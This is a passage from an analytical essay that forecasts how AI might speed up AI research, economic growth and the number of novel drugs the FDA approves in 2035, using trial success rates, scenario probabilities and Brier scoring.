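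The high ratings are weak evidence of good judgment, because an idea can look promising and still fail when someone tries it. A more direct test would be to have models try to match a training method that people had invented but not yet published, so that the models could not have learned about it in training. The models would try first with a small budget for experiments and then with ten times as much. If the larger budget brought them much closer to the human method, the main limit would be computing, but if it helped only slightly, the main limit would be judgment.

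AI may also speed up some parts of AI research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed. AI might make that improvement within weeks. Progress would then slow unless AI could help with harder problems, such as designing a new kind of model. A few months of rapid progress are therefore weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

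### From better AI to a larger economy

Even if AI research accelerates itself, the rest of the economy may not speed up with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. A model could become superhuman at tasks that can be scored automatically, including most of the optimization in AI research, while improving slowly at managing a hospital. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

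In another loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, because someone has to build and power the data centers. But it already operates within AI companies, and it doesn't require the whole economy to grow faster first.

The earlier ceilings show how much AI could raise GDP by automating only mental work. If recursive self-improvement made all remote work free over ten years while physical work stayed as it is, GDP would end up between 19 and 125 percent larger, with σ between 0.3 and 0.5. The size of the gain would depend mainly on how many people and how much money moved to the remaining work. That would add about 2 to 8 percentage points to annual growth over the decade. At the upper end, this would be the fastest decade of growth in American history, but far short of 30 percent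 a year. Growth would fall back afterwards unless AI had also begun to automate physical work.

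## A worked forecast: new medicines

Drug development requires both mental work that AI already does well and tests in people that nobody can yet skip. The forecast is for the number of novel drugs that the main drug center of the FDA, the American drug regulator, will approve in calendar year 2035. A novel drug has an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved before.

Counts of new drugs for the same year differ. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 novel drugs for 2025, or 58 with the vaccines, gene therapies and other products that a second FDA center approved. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from a company that runs clinical trials, counts 53 new substances launched in the United States that year. The forecast uses the FDA's narrower count because the agency publishes it every January.

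The center approved an average of about 47 novel drugs a year between 2016 and 2025, ranging from 22 to 59. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 approvals by September 11, 2026, a pace that would give about 57 for the year. The yearly count has a standard deviation of about ten, so one good year is weak evidence of a trend.

### From target to approval

A drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think drives a disease. They then look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in the laboratory and in animals before beginning trials in people. The success rates below cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The trial lengths follow the FDA's general guide, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

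| Stage | Main question | Time | Share that succeed | Left from 100 entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | Which target and which compound? | 2.6 to 5 years | No figure | 100 |
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to 2 years | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group? | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 7.2 |
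| FDA review | Is the evidence good enough? | 10 to 12 months | 92% | 6.7 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92, or 6.7 percent, so companies start trials of about 15 drugs for each one that reaches the market. The rate has been falling. BIO, the industry's American trade group, put it at 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020.

The trial and review times in the table add up to at most eight years, yet the median drug took ten years in 2025. IQVIA (2026) names slow enrollment, long trials and the gaps between trials as the main causes of delay. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the median had fallen to 8.9 years in 2024, and that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9.

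*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports estimates of the cost per approved drug ranging from about $879 million to $2.6 billion. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites a 2016 estimate that the clinical phase accounts for 69 percent of research and development spending.

### Where improvement pays most

The next table improves one stage at a time and leaves the others alone.

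| Stage improved | Overall success after a gain of ten points | Approvals after that gain | Approvals if the stage never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 8.1% | 1.21× | 2.1× |
| Phase II | 9.0% | 1.36× | 3.6× |
| Phase III | 7.9% | 1.18× | 1.8× |
| FDA review (gain of eight points) | 7.2% | 1.09× | 1.09× |

A ten-point increase in the success rate helps most in Phase II, where the rate is lowest and the proportional gain is therefore largest. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that moving a company from the median Phase II success rate to the top quarter would save $383 million per approval.

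The table also assumes that companies can pay for every later trial needed by drugs that pass the earlier ones. If Phase I success rises from 47 to 75 percent, 75 of every 100 drugs need a Phase II trial instead of 47, an increase of 60 percent. A company that can afford only 47 Phase II trials gets the same number of approvals as before, and its only gain is running fewer Phase I trials. A higher Phase II success rate avoids this problem because it produces more approvals from the same number of Phase II trials, although more drugs then need Phase III trials.

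### What instant discovery would save

Suppose AI could find the target and design a perfect candidate instantly. ASPE's source puts the whole non-clinical phase at about 31 months, while *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives four to five years as typical for the work from target to finished compound. Instant discovery would therefore save about 2.6 to 4.5 years. Trials and review would still take ten years, so the total would fall from 12.6 or 14.5 years to 10, a speedup of 1.26 to 1.45 times by Amdahl's law.

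A drug that entered its first trial in January 2027 and took the median time would win approval in January 2037, after the forecast's deadline. Some drugs move much faster, especially in cancer, but unless trials get shorter, most of the drugs the FDA approves in 2035 will be ones that companies are already testing or are about to test.

Companies could also spend any savings from cheaper discovery on trials. If the non-clinical 31 percent of the budget became free, they could run 1.45 times as many trials of the present kind. The ceiling formula for a laboratory that moves its money gives a factor of 2.1 when σ is 0.5. Both figures are too high for AI alone, because much of the non-clinical budget pays for chemistry and animal tests.

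### AI-designed drugs so far

The best-known evidence comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 examined 75 drugs that AI-focused biotechnology companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase II. These samples are so small that the 95 percent confidence intervals for the true success rates run from 69 to 96 percent in Phase I and from 17 to 69 percent in Phase II.

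Jayatunga and colleagues considered 40 percent close to the industry's usual Phase II success rate, but Norstella puts the usual rate at 28 percent. The estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about what to count as a program and a success. By Norstella's benchmark, the AI-designed drugs did rather well in Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a fairer comparison, between similar companies in the same years. Among small companies, drugs developed with AI had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I, well above that of their peers, but in Phase II their rate was about the same as their peers'. Too few had finished Phase III to analyze. The sample is again small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

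*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a convincing explanation for this pattern. Phase I mainly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule and how long it stays in the blood, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase II tests the biological idea behind the drug, and even a well-designed drug will fail if its target doesn't drive the disease. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, suspect that even the Phase I advantage is partly due to selection, because most AI programs have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

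IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a newer count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. These counts can't be read as success rates, because many of the drugs are still in their first trial. Some AI-enabled drugs have clearly failed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug proved safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough, and Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS missed the main goal of its trial.

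As of November 18, 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three candidates are far along:

| Drug | Condition | Status | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase III trials, 786 people each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase III in China, about 320 patients | October 2029 |

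The date for zasocitinib comes from pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The drug performed well in two Phase III trials, where about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 percent on placebo. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it also beat a rival pill. But it is a poor test of AI because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined physics simulation with machine learning to find a compound for a target researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

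Rentosertib is a more informative case, because both its target and its molecule came from AI. In a 12-week Phase II trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters at the top dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The disease lasts for years, so the Phase III trial will treat patients for a year. Discovery took about 18 months, which saved around three years. But the drug entered Phase I in 2021, and one of the trial's lead investigators doesn't expect approval until about 2029 or 2030.

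AI has increased the supply of good molecules, but Phase II results have barely moved. This evidence works like the second of the four tests for a binding constraint. The constraint seems to be knowledge of what works in people, as it was with combinatorial chemistry, which didn't stop the fall in drugs per research dollar.

### Whether testing in people remains the limit

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He uses "powerful AI" to mean millions of copies of a system smarter than most Nobel Prize winners. He expects such a system to run the whole research process, including choosing experiments, inventing measuring tools and directing laboratory work, as well as analyzing data. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need many patients to detect a small benefit.

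The arithmetic supports his last point. To detect a benefit reliably, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. Each group needs about 400 patients if d is 0.2, but only about 100 if d is 0.4. Doubling a drug's effect therefore cuts the number of patients by three quarters, and at the same pace, enrollment would take about four months instead of 16.3.

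But companies also run large trials to look for harm. To be 95 percent sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, they need about 3,000 patients with no cases among them, however well the drug works. A trial must also last at least a year if it has to show a benefit at one year. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that about ten patients in each group would have been enough to show it, but the FDA's decision will come seven years after the compound was identified.

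On the other side, ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis that describes AI's net effect on drug development so far as "positive but modest". On this view, nobody can know what a drug will do in the human body without testing it there. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company founded to design drugs with AI, could put this view to the test. According to IntuitionLabs, the company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not begun a clinical trial by July. Its chief executive had already moved the target for its first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

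The two sides disagree about whether better thinking can replace some of the data that now come only from patients. If it can, AI should choose better targets, and Phase II success should rise well before the number of approvals does. Phase II success hasn't risen so far, but the drugs that have finished Phase II came from AI systems several years old, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems might do with the same data.

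The number of approvals is also a poor test of Amodei's claim, because a pill that prevented most heart disease would count once, the same as a slightly better eye drop. If progress did produce ten times as many approvals from the present number of drugs entering trials, the overall success rate would have to be 67 percent, or about 90 percent at each stage.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines made faster

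The COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorization. Vaccines approved in the five years before had taken a median of nine years and four months, or 16 times as long.

Faster thinking explains very little of this. Moderna chose the genetic sequence for its vaccine within about two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, because earlier research on related coronaviruses had already identified the target and how to stabilize it. The FDA authorized the vaccine that December, so design took less than 1 percent of the time.

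| Delay | How people shortened it | What made that possible | Whether ordinary drugs could do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between trials | Companies overlapped the phases | Governments carried much of the financial risk | Yes, at a cost |
| Enrollment | Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in under four months | Nearly every adult was eligible and many wanted to help | Partly |
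| Waiting for results | Infections accumulated quickly | A raging epidemic | Rarely |
| Manufacturing | Companies built capacity before they had results | Advance orders worth billions | Yes, at a cost |
| Review | The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine three weeks after the application | Emergency powers and priority over other work | For a few drugs |

The Pfizer trial needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 to show that the vaccine worked, because 162 of them were in the placebo group. If fewer people had been catching the virus, the same trial could have taken far longer. The emergency authorizations also wouldn't count in this forecast, which requires full approval and leaves out vaccines.

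Ordinary companies could overlap their trials too, but they usually have good reason to wait. Suppose a company spends $50 million per drug preparing for Phase III before it knows the Phase II result. If 28 percent of drugs succeed in Phase II, it would prepare for an average of 3.6 drugs for each one that went on, at a cost of $179 million. At a success rate of 50 percent, the cost would fall to $100 million. By better predicting which drugs will succeed, AI could make it cheaper to prepare early and so shorten the overall trial process, even if the trials themselves didn't change.

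Regulators are already copying part of the COVID-19 approach. The FDA has a pilot program that aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs it considers national priorities. Removing the whole review would save about one of the ten years.

### An illustrative forecast

The probabilities here illustrate the method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. They start from a baseline of 55 approvals in 2035 if nothing about drug development changes, which is between the annual average of 49 since 2017 and the current pace of 57. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new substances a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025, so it expects no surge.

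Raising the Phase II success rate from 28 to 38 percent would lift the baseline to about 75 approvals a year. Shortening trials would bring drugs to approval sooner but raise the yearly count only temporarily. If the median time fell steadily from ten years to six between 2027 and 2035, the approvals in those nine years would come from 13 years of drugs entering trials, which would raise the yearly count by a factor of 13/9, or 1.44. After that, the count would fall back.

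| Scenario | What happens | Typical result | Range that defines it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing stays slow | Success rates and trial times stay near today's | 55 | Under 65 | 50% |
| Better targets | Phase II success reaches 38% | 75 | 65 to 99 | 35% |
| Better targets and faster trials | Phase II success reaches 40% and clinical time falls to six years | 113 | 100 or more | 15% |

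The median forecast is 65 approvals, with an 80 percent chance that the number falls between 45 and 115. Each scenario is defined only by a range of approvals, so a year with 80 approvals would count as the middle scenario even if faster trials alone had produced that number.

The forecast depends most on the Phase II success rate, where each additional percentage point adds about two approvals a year. A drug approved in 2035 will usually have finished Phase II by about 2030, so AI has only a few years to improve the choice of targets. That is the main reason the slow scenario gets a 50 percent chance despite the speed of AI progress. The fastest scenario gets as much as 15 percent because experts badly underestimated AI in mathematics, but no more because shorter trials need the agreement of regulators and companies, who lengthened trials in 2025.

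In the fastest scenario, the next limit might be the FDA. It had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Yet it met its deadline for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, and approvals rose in 2026, so reviewers don't appear to be the binding constraint so far. If their load is now 0.7 of capacity, twice as many applications would raise it to 1.4, and a backlog would grow. Trials could also run short of patients, since more of them would recruit from the same group.

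### Signs to watch each year

Few people will wait until 2036 to learn whether the forecast was any good. These figures come out much sooner.

| Sign | Latest figure | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II success of drugs developed with AI | About the same as peers | It is ten points higher by 2029 | It is still the same in 2030 |
| Median time from first trial to approval | 10 years | It falls below 8 by 2030 | It is 10 or more in 2030 |
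| Time to enroll a trial | 16.3 months | It falls below 12 | It keeps rising |
| Phase III trials of GB-0895 and rentosertib | Under way | Both succeed | Both fail |
| Novel drugs that the FDA reviews on time | 44 of 46 | Reviews get shorter | Many decisions come late |

The first row matters most, but it will be noisy for years. Around 100 AI-developed drugs need to finish Phase II before a ten-point advantage would be hard to attribute to chance, and the count IntuitionLabs cites had eight. The two Phase III trials are more dramatic but less informative, because two successes would not be surprising. At the ordinary success rate of 55 percent, both would succeed about 30 percent of the time if the trials are independent.

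A forecaster should also watch how many drugs enter trials, since more attempts could raise approvals even if success rates stay the same. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) breaks down the industry's pipeline by phase.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast's probabilities were from what happened. For each possible result, the forecaster takes the probability they gave it and subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't. They then square each difference and add up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 2.

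If the FDA approves 58 novel drugs in 2035, the forecast above scores (0.50 − 1)² + 0.35² + 0.15², or 0.395. The table compares it with three others.

| Forecast (under 65, 65 to 99, 100 or more) | Score if under 65 | Score if 65 to 99 | Score if 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast above (50%, 35%, 15%) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Confident skeptic (90%, 9%, 1%) | 0.02 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Enthusiast (10%, 30%, 60%) | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
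| No opinion (a third each) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of 100 or more approvals is 15 percent, and the score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome on that question alone. A forecaster who says 15 percent can expect a score of 0.1275, while one who says zero or 30 percent can expect 0.15.

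One result can't show who forecasts well, because the confident skeptic would win easily if the count was 58, whether or not 90 percent was a sensible figure. The forecaster therefore needs many questions, some with early deadlines. One is whether the FDA will approve zasocitinib by March 31, 2027. The FDA reports that 85 percent of the novel drugs it approved in 2025 won approval on the first attempt, but that figure leaves out the drugs it rejected. It approved 39 on the first attempt and sent rejection letters for 18, so the first-attempt success rate may have been as low as 68 percent. Zasocitinib's trial results justify a higher figure, perhaps 90 percent. A 4 percent chance of a late decision lowers the forecast to about 86 percent.

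### Errors to check for

Skeptics can always name another bottleneck after AI gets past the last one. They said first that AI could not design a drug fit for human trials, then that no such drug had passed Phase II, and now that none has won approval. Each claim was true at the time, and the next bottleneck may be real, but it is a mistake to leave the forecast unchanged each time AI gets past one. If rentosertib succeeds in Phase III, anyone who still expects no effect by 2035 should have to say which result would change their mind. Skeptics should write that down in advance, along with what counts as an AI-discovered drug, and so should enthusiasts who keep moving a deadline back.

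Today's limits can also change. The median time from first trial to approval was ten years in 2025, but more than a year shorter in 2024. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that people can remove much of the waiting when they are willing to pay to do so. A forecaster should estimate the probability that each limit will change by the deadline, as the third scenario does, and give a reason for the estimate.

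Finally, actual gains may fall short of a ceiling or exceed it. If no drug failed in Phase II, the FDA could approve about 196 novel drugs in 2035 instead of 55, but there is no evidence that AI will eliminate those failures, and companies would have to pay for 3.6 times as many Phase III trials. The speedup of 1.26 to 1.45 from instant discovery assumes that trials stay as they are, so it would be too low if better drugs needed smaller trials, just as the 3 percent ceiling was too low for electric motors.
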